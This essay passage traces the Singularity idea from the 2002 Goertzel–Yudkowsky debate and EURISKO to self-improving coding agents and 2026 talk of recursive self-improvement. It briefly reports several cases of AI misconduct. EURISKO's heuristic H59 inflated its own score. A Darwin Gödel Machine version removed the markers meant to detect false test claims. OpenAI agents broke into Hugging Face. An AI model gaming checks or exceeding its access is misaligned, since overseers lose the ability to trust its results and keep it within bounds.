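They also disagreed about how an AI would learn to think. Goertzel expected it to pick up patterns of thought by solving problems with people. Mathematics books rarely explain which strategies work for which kinds of proof, and students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers learn similarly, from other people's code and experienced colleagues. He thought learning to program without those sources would be "a LOT slower".

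Yudkowsky asked what kind of algorithm could absorb abstract patterns of thought from a record of things people had said. He predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work. Goertzel replied that his system's general method for learning procedures would handle it.

The order mattered because an AI that learned to program first could already redesign itself by the time it reached the human level, and might then pass people quickly. If it learned language first, people might work alongside it for years before it could improve itself much. Goertzel wrote that if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, the gap (presumably in time) between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller, and Yudkowsky answered, "Quite." Goertzel added that he thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to produce a self-improving AI in the foreseeable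 future, but that he would be happy to be wrong.

### EURISKO, the model for a seed AI

Yudkowsky had a real program in mind, Lenat's EURISKO, which *The Plan to Singularity* ranked above every other attempt at a seed AI and above all other AI programs. The idea behind EURISKO, as he had summarized it in 1998, was that heuristics (rules of thumb) that apply to every subject also apply to heuristics, and so can improve themselves.

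Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that the program grew out of the failure of an earlier one, AM, which started with basic ideas about sets and worked its way to arithmetic and prime numbers. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) reports that AM stalled after about two hundred discoveries, and that the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM had heuristics suited to sets but no way to invent new ones for numbers.

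EURISKO could invent heuristics because Lenat stored each one as a record with labelled parts, such as its conditions, its actions and a score for its usefulness. The program could therefore experiment on heuristics as it did on anything else. It once tried to make a successful heuristic more general by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version was no better, so the program deleted it and made a rule against that kind of change.

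EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat ran the program for about 1,300 hours, and it fought some 10,000 simulated battles in that time. Most human players entered about twenty ships with enormous guns. EURISKO entered 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and won the 1981 tournament. It won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

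Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. The first hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. A hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time and removed heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win.

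EURISKO's work on its own code is the best evidence from before 2002 about the dispute on SL4, and it mostly supports Goertzel. Lenat had given the program descriptions of about half of its own functions and of two hundred common functions in Lisp, the language he wrote it in. EURISKO found that a fast test for whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower test for whether they are equal, and it searched its own code for places to make the change. Most of these changes introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat had also let the program edit the part that decided what to do next, but this "always resulted in bugs", partly because EURISKO had too little information about programming.

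EURISKO had direct access to the code and could run it as often as needed, the advantages Yudkowsky would later emphasise, but these weren't enough. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable balance, where almost any random change breaks something. EURISKO succeeded only with code that he had divided into small pieces with known purposes. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that an AI has to understand what its code is for, and that EURISKO did not.

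The program also found ways to exploit its scoring system. One new heuristic, H59, quickly earned a score of 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat could not see why. It was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

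The research did not lead to a runaway. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat moved on to Cyc. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that a thousand programmers would be playing with EURISKO if its source code were available. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death in 2023, and that one of them got it running "with almost no changes". By then, language models could write short programs from English descriptions.

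### The self-optimising compiler

The *Plan* proposed to reach a seed AI through programming tools. Yudkowsky wanted to create a new programming language, Flare, and an AI system called Aicore that understood programs written in it. Programmers would first use the AI to find bugs. Once the AI could translate Flare into machine code and back, it could read all of its own program and start to optimise itself. He credited this idea, the "self-optimizing compiler", to Clemmensen.

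Yudkowsky did not expect the compiler to start the Singularity. He thought a later version of Aicore might be "capable of all kinds of coding tricks" but still unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. He also worried that when many copies of the AI shared their improvements, they might find all the easy ones in the first two days.

Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no way" people could program by telling a computer what they wanted in ordinary language before the self-optimising compiler existed, because the programs would run too slowly. But it did happen first, through language models that turn requests in English into ordinary code, which runs as fast as code that people write. He had considered something like this, suggesting that without better hardware there might be AIs that write programs instead of programs that think, but he still placed it after the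 compiler.

He was more accurate about what AI would be useful for. He wanted the first AI industry to earn its money by making software cheaper, not by replacing human experts, and companies now pay a great deal for AI that can program. But the models that do this work also answer questions in medicine and law, so the narrow programming tool he imagined never became a separate stage.

### Webmind and Novamente

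Goertzel's first attempt at general AI was Webmind. He pictured a mind as many small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents, and he hoped all the abilities of a mind would emerge from their interaction. At its peak, the team had fifty scientists and engineers on four continents. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) estimated that with funding they could finish a program that held intelligent conversations within 18 to 24 months, and that it would be able to rewrite its own source code a couple of years after that. So a year before the argument on SL4, he already expected language to come first.

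By then the company had closed. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalled that its seed money was enough for only a few months, so the founders turned parts of the unfinished AI into a program that read the news and predicted financial markets. Sales were slower than they had expected, and so was work on the AI, partly because Goertzel had no experience building large software systems. Webmind ran out of money when the Internet boom ended and shut down on 2 April 2001. It had produced the market predictor and a large amount of code, but no program that could converse as he had planned.

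Some of the team continued with a new system, Novamente. In February 2002 they told the SL4 list that Novamente would first modify itself by rewriting "schemas", small programs in a simpler language that controlled how it thought, and would leave its main source code alone. Schemas ran about a hundred times slower than ordinary code, and the team hoped to reduce this to ten times. Leitl objected that a machine trying to bootstrap itself needs more computing power, not less. Samantha Atkins, another list member, answered that clear code helps both people and machines to think, and that speeding it up could be automated later.

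EURISKO's results support the team's caution, since it also did best with small pieces of code whose purpose was clear. However, the design did not lead to a mind. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists software for controlling virtual pets in games, a tool for analysing English sentences and more than twenty consulting contracts. Goertzel also released an open-source AI system, OpenCog. None of these programs came near human intelligence by rewriting its own code.

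In the 2007 reply to Kurzweil and Drew McDermott that Proulx summarised, Goertzel still argued that researchers had a better chance of reaching AGI by designing it than by following Kurzweil's idea of copying the brain. McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had criticised Kurzweil's argument in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Goertzel had explained part of his reasoning in the Webmind article. He took seriously the objection that the only ways to make a mind might be to copy the brain or to simulate evolution, but he argued that nobody knew enough about the brain to copy it and no computer was powerful enough to simulate evolution. He thought psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy together gave enough clues to design a mind directly.

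Today's leading systems are somewhere between design and evolution. Engineers design a neural network's structure and training method, but training adjusts its billions of numbers, called weights, through a long automatic search, without anyone choosing each value. Goertzel was right that nobody had to copy a brain, but he had expected designers to do much of what the search does.

### Language models learned to talk first

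OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, could write fluent essays in 2020. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested it on 164 short programming problems, and it solved none of them. Codex, a version trained further on public code, solved 28.8% on its first attempt. Larger jobs took longer to master. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, a test of whether models could fix real problems in existing software, and the best model fixed about 2%. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

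Goertzel was therefore right about the order, if fluency counts as mastering language, but his explanation was only partly right. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on code from scratch ended up about as good at programming as one that had first learned from ordinary text, although the second model learned faster. Learning English first helped, but the model didn't need to be fluent in it before it could learn to program. GPT-3's failure may have had more to do with its training data than with the difficulty of programming.

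In both cases, the models learned from code that people had written. Goertzel had said that programmers learn largely by reading other people's code, and this turned out to be true of machines too. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to depend much less on human examples. He had also doubted that any algorithm could absorb patterns of thought from a record of human statements, but models trained to predict the next word turned out to do that very well.

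But the models learned from far more text than any student could read, not by working with people in a shared environment as Goertzel had imagined. He had wanted Webmind to read the Internet, but he planned to base its ability to understand on his own theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky had ruled out building a mind from a few simple principles. Neither expected a fairly simple training method and a huge body of text to teach a machine both language and programming.

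Yudkowsky was right about what makes code a good subject for a machine. AI companies now also train models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. A computer tests the results, so a model can practise millions of times without a person checking its work. This is the fast experience Yudkowsky described in 2002, and it is one of the main reasons models improved so quickly at programming after 2023.

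### Systems that rewrite code, including their own

Both men assumed that an AI's intelligence would be in source code that it could read. A language model's intelligence is mostly in its weights. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and a model can't read its weights the way it reads a program. An AI can try to improve a system like itself by rewriting the software around the model, making the training more efficient, or helping to train a successor.

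AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs by a kind of evolution. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49. The system also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

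AlphaEvolve has also slightly improved the models it depends on. It made one of the core calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. If each new generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about seventy generations. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to what people on the lists meant by a seed AI. It is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run tests, and it edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it for eighty rounds and tested each new version on programming problems. They kept many weaker versions because these sometimes had better descendants. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test with several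 programming languages. The changes to its code included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to generate several solutions and choose among them. The results were worse when a fixed agent made the changes, so some of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself.

In February 2002, Yudkowsky had distinguished between a mind that deliberately changes its contents and one that changes its source code. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its source code, but not the language model that does most of its reasoning. This limits what such a system can achieve, because better tools help only as far as the model can use them.

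Like EURISKO, it could edit its own code, and it cheated in much the same way as EURISKO's heuristic H59 had forty years earlier. The researchers asked it to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they hadn't. One version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

A machine that programs well is also not always good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2025) found that an agent's own coding score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform, so it selected agents by their descendants' results instead. Yudkowsky's argument that a machine with a talent for code would soon redesign itself assumes a closer link between the two abilities than this result suggests.

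More recently, in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent spend about two days editing the program that trains a small language model. The agent found around twenty helpful changes, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by about 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, so the changes did not just fix obvious mistakes. But the agent was improving a small model, not the much larger one it ran on.

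Goertzel predicted that machines would understand human knowledge well before they could drastically redesign themselves, and so far he has been right. But that order may not bring the long interval that he and Yudkowsky associated with it. The interval depends on how well an AI can program when it reaches the human level in everything else, whichever skill it learned first. Today's models became strong programmers while they were still worse than people at many other kinds of work. If they catch up in the rest, they will already have much of the programming skill that Yudkowsky expected to make the last step short.

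## Whether the three accounts are one idea, and what the word means now

After years of argument about the Singularity, some members of the Extropians list were still unsure what it was. In July 2001 Spike Jones told the list that the more he learned about the idea, the more it puzzled him. When he saw Yudkowsky's definition, which he took to mean the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, he realised he had misunderstood the word. He also couldn't see why a very capable machine would automatically start improving itself, because he didn't know what would motivate it.

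### The thread of July 2001

Harvey Newstrom remembered a more general meaning. In *What is the singularity?*, Newstrom (2001) wrote that any exponential growth curve soon becomes almost vertical, and that nobody can predict what lies beyond that point. He thought self-modifying AI might cause such growth, but so might runaway nanotechnology or "the advent of a true religion". He suspected that people who expected AI to be the earliest and most likely cause had made it part of the definition. He wasn't certain, and asked whether anyone else remembered the older meaning.

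His mathematics was loose, because an exponential curve resembles a wall only on a graph scaled to fit its latest values.

Less than two hours later, Yudkowsky posted "The True Name of the Singularity", a letter that the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* had printed in March 2000. In it, Yudkowsky argued that the word had returned to its original meaning, a mathematical function that goes to infinity. From mathematics it had moved to the centres of black holes, and Vinge then applied it to the difficulty of understanding a future that contains beings more intelligent than the author. Others then tried to calculate when the Singularity would come. The most famous calculation matched Moore's law to an estimate of the brain's computing power and gave 2035. Another was for the year when human lifespan would start to rise by more than a year every year. Meanwhile some people, including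 Yudkowsky, speculated "half-seriously" that computers designing computers would improve without limit. The two ideas merged until any graph that went to infinity seemed to count, even one of world population that did so in 2029.

Yudkowsky concluded that the word really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of people's predictions, but others went on defining it differently. Michael Butler offered a working definition in which "everything seems to be happening at once" and the rate of change becomes incalculable. Molloy replied with what he called Yudkowsky's definition, AI that exceeds the smartest humans. Like Jones, Molloy had narrowed the definition, since Yudkowsky's own wording also covered enhanced people.

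Newstrom's memory was better than Yudkowsky's letter suggests. Von Neumann's remark, made decades before Vinge's, was about accelerating technology in general, and the Extropians had been told in the 1996 *Nanotechnology* letter that computing power would become infinite. But Yudkowsky was right that Vinge meant something more specific.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By September 2007, Yudkowsky had stopped looking for one true meaning of "Singularity" and had divided discussions of it into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

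| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change than they have seen in the past | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, Alvin Toffler(?) |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
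| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the rise quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

(The question mark after Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, is Yudkowsky's.)

The core claims are consistent and support one another. If technology is accelerating, people will learn to build smarter minds sooner. Those minds will then speed up technology, including the technology for improving minds, and a world with such minds will be stranger than one that just has better gadgets.

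The three schools' strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster in 2007 assumed that computing power would double every two years until 2099. After those 46 doublings, computers would be about seventy trillion times as powerful. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a forecast contradicts both of the other schools if it continues past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the strong event horizon claim, nobody could make such a forecast for 2099, because minds beyond human understanding would have made the decisions in between. According to the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is far too low, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would not take two years over each doubling. These two claims also contradict each other, because a rapid rise to superintelligence is a prediction about what smarter minds will do.

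Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which someone hears only that a group of nerds expects something huge to happen and concludes that it is a religion. The old Extropian FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He didn't count this as a school because it had no premises or conclusions, and he thought a school needed an argument as well as a definition.

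By that standard, the definition he had used on the lists would fail too. "The technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence" names an event but doesn't specify how fast it would happen or what would follow. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools both start from this event, which partly explains why list members could talk about the Singularity for years without noticing that they disagreed.

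### Whether the scheme is fair to Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge belongs to all three schools if the core claims are the test. He opens his 1993 essay with the acceleration of technological progress and names the coming creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the great change ahead. He then quotes Good's argument and says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway", objecting only that Good ignored the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. In his 2005 talk, he again starts from the exponential improvement of computers and says that if it continues for a few more decades, the "killer app" would be an intellect that surpasses people.

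Yudkowsky was still right to associate the event horizon with Vinge, who returned to it throughout his life. But Vinge (2010) thought people could at least study the years leading up to the Singularity, so he did not consider everything about it unpredictable. Yudkowsky's wording of the strong claim, that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", also leaves out the concessions Vinge made in 1998.

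The scheme describes Kurzweil's forecasting method accurately, but it leaves out his superintelligent researchers, who would speed up their own improvement, and the event horizon that he meant the word "singularity" to suggest.

The classification works much better for arguments than for people, since Yudkowsky himself had moved between schools. His 1996 essay relied on hardware trends and predicted a Singularity by 2021, which is the strong form of accelerating change. His letter of 2000 combined superhuman intelligence with the failure of prediction.

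### Sandberg's nine meanings

In a survey for AI researchers, Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings. Three of them correspond to Yudkowsky's schools, and he noted that Bostrom had already seen much the same grouping in 1998. He listed the emergence of superintelligence, the Singularity Institute's official definition, separately. The remaining five were:

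- technology that helps people develop better technology faster
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity
- a crisis in a world that has become too complex and interconnected to stay stable
- the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, thought plausible

Sandberg added that a singularity might be local, affecting one machine or a small group, or global, affecting the whole economy. It might also happen on any timescale from computational to historical. In these terms, Yudkowsky's singularity was local and very fast, while Hanson's was global and slower.

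In one of Sandberg's models, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so the machines seem to make little progress for a long time and then suddenly overtake people. This would meet the Singularity Institute's definition, but it involves neither accelerating change nor an intelligence explosion.

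Sandberg also criticised economists for choosing equations that could never produce explosive growth. One paper he discussed ruled out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, and so accepted only exponential growth. Sandberg replied that a model with an infinity in it may describe growth well until something it omits takes over. World population, one of the examples in Yudkowsky's letter, had followed a curve that would reach infinity in 2029. The curve described past growth quite accurately but was useless as a forecast, because population growth stopped following it in the 1970s.

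### Chalmers keeps the intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to turn the idea into an argument people could check. Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He used the word only for a moderate sense between these, Good's intelligence explosion.

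He wrote AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

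Every line of Chalmers's argument has the qualification "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, or deliberate prevention. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These figures were cautious, and he thought the steps to AI+ and AI++ might well take only years.

Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, his name for the doubling series, in which computers that design computers get faster but not more intelligent. Suppose each doubling of speed in Yudkowsky's version of the series also makes the machine 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, in just under four years, it is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original. If speed stayed constant, ten generations would produce the same gain in twenty years. The two explosions are therefore logically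 independent, although together they are much more dramatic.

Chalmers made the argument harder to dismiss by dropping infinity and unpredictability. Critics have to say which premise they reject, and can't simply point out that nothing physical becomes infinite. But his definition is also stricter than the one most people used on the lists. For Yudkowsky in 2000, a single mind somewhat smarter than any human would have been enough, while Chalmers requires such minds to go on to produce superintelligence. A machine that surpassed every human but never led to superintelligence would therefore meet only Yudkowsky's definition.

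Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he treated "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for the same thing.

### How the Singularity Institute lost the name

An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit had prompted Chalmers to write his paper. The Singularity Institute had started these annual conferences with Kurzweil in 2006. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 blog post, the speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and only the occasional speaker from the institute discussed the intelligence explosion.

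Singularity University used the word even more loosely. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported its launch in 2009, with Kurzweil as chancellor. Its founder, Peter Diamandis, had got the idea from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil wanted students to apply "exponentially growing information technologies" to humanity's problems. This aim involves accelerating change but not a Singularity, and Yudkowsky called it "technoyay". *The Singularity Wars* reports that graduates had begun to say "I was at Singularity last week", as someone might say "I was at Harvard", and recommends giving up the word. One commenter defended the university, arguing that Kurzweil meant accelerating change by the Singularity and that the university helped people contribute to it.

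In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university. The next month it announced that it would become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). Its market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Some had also warned that an organisation's name should be general because its activities may change. The new name also suited the institute's shift towards technical research. None of these reasons involved doubt about the intelligence explosion, and the institute kept its mission of making smarter-than-human intelligence benefit society.

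### "The Gentle Singularity" and after

Altman brought the word back into wide use in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called using AI to help build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when facing forwards and flat when looking back.

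Altman took his vocabulary from all three schools, but his argument mostly follows Kurzweil. He forecast particular kinds of AI for 2026 and 2027, and expected people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge's event horizon was a limit on such forecasts, but Altman may have meant only that there was no way back. A traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its horizon, which fits Altman's remark that the approach to superintelligence had been less weird than he expected. It also resembles Moravec's view that someone moving along the curve would find it smooth. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

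Critics mostly objected to the idea that the singularity would be gentle. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised Altman's thesis as AI being "all upside". That is unfair, since Altman wrote that some classes of jobs would disappear entirely and that researchers still had to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. But he gave no reason to think they would solve it in time, so Mowshowitz's objection stands.

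Altman has not been consistent about whether the Singularity has begun. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same. On the December podcast, Altman said humanity was only on the eve of it. If the Singularity is a long acceleration, it has no exact beginning, so he could defend all these statements, but listeners learn very little from them.

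*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Altman's version with Kurzweil's, which it describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That description is much closer to Vinge's account. The article also quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who thought the singularity would require an AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. He said this had not happened at Hugging Face, because the agents were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's definition is about a machine's independence, so it falls outside all three schools.

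Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a product presentation in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) asked him about it afterwards for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, and Hassabis said that to him the term meant "the era that we're in". This is the loosest form of accelerating change. It doesn't require a superhuman mind, and no observation could show it to be wrong.

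### "Recursive self-improvement" takes over

People at the AI companies now often call Good and Yudkowsky's idea "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic published an account of how AI was speeding up its own work, in June 2026. Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that few ideas were exciting AI experts as much.

The new term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), is more precise than "singularity", but people still disagree about how much the AI has to do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it means an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, which has not happened yet. Fortune (2026) describes it as AI building the next generation "with little human intervention". The programmer Simon Willison defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which they already do. Willison (2026)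 also joked that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI", and complained that one of the company's articles didn't explain the abbreviation.

That article, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), treats RSI as something to measure progress towards. By August, the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human help. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also gave a checkable date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

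These uses follow the core claim of the intelligence explosion but don't commit anyone to the strong claim. Anthropic considered three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors. It thought the evidence pointed to the second. Even in the third, it expected ordinary life to change only as fast as its slowest parts, because more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" or hold elections early. But Anthropic admitted it had no good intuitions about what such a world would look like, which is close to Vinge's core claim.

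In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), combined the schools more openly. He attributed progress mainly to growing computing power and credited Kurzweil with predicting its effect on machine intelligence. He strongly expected this progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He also thought researchers were finding it increasingly hard to understand exactly how capable their systems were, which is an early, mild form of the unpredictability Vinge described. Unlike Kurzweil as Yudkowsky portrayed him in 2002, Pachocki thought people could and should change the course of this progress. He wanted governments to coordinate and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, which in Chalmers's terms would be a deliberate defeater.

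Sandberg's distinction between local and global singularities has become a practical dispute. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced hidden limits on how well its new model would help outsiders develop frontier language models, and withdrew the policy after researchers objected. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, suggested that to slow recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model should let everyone else use it for frontier research but not do so itself. A rival could still use that model to build a better one, so Howard was wrong to write that the frontier would then stand still "by definition". His proposal would spread self-improvement across the industry, much as Hanson expected, instead of leaving it inside one company. Howard himself did not want to slow self-improvement, and preferred to open it to as many people as possible.
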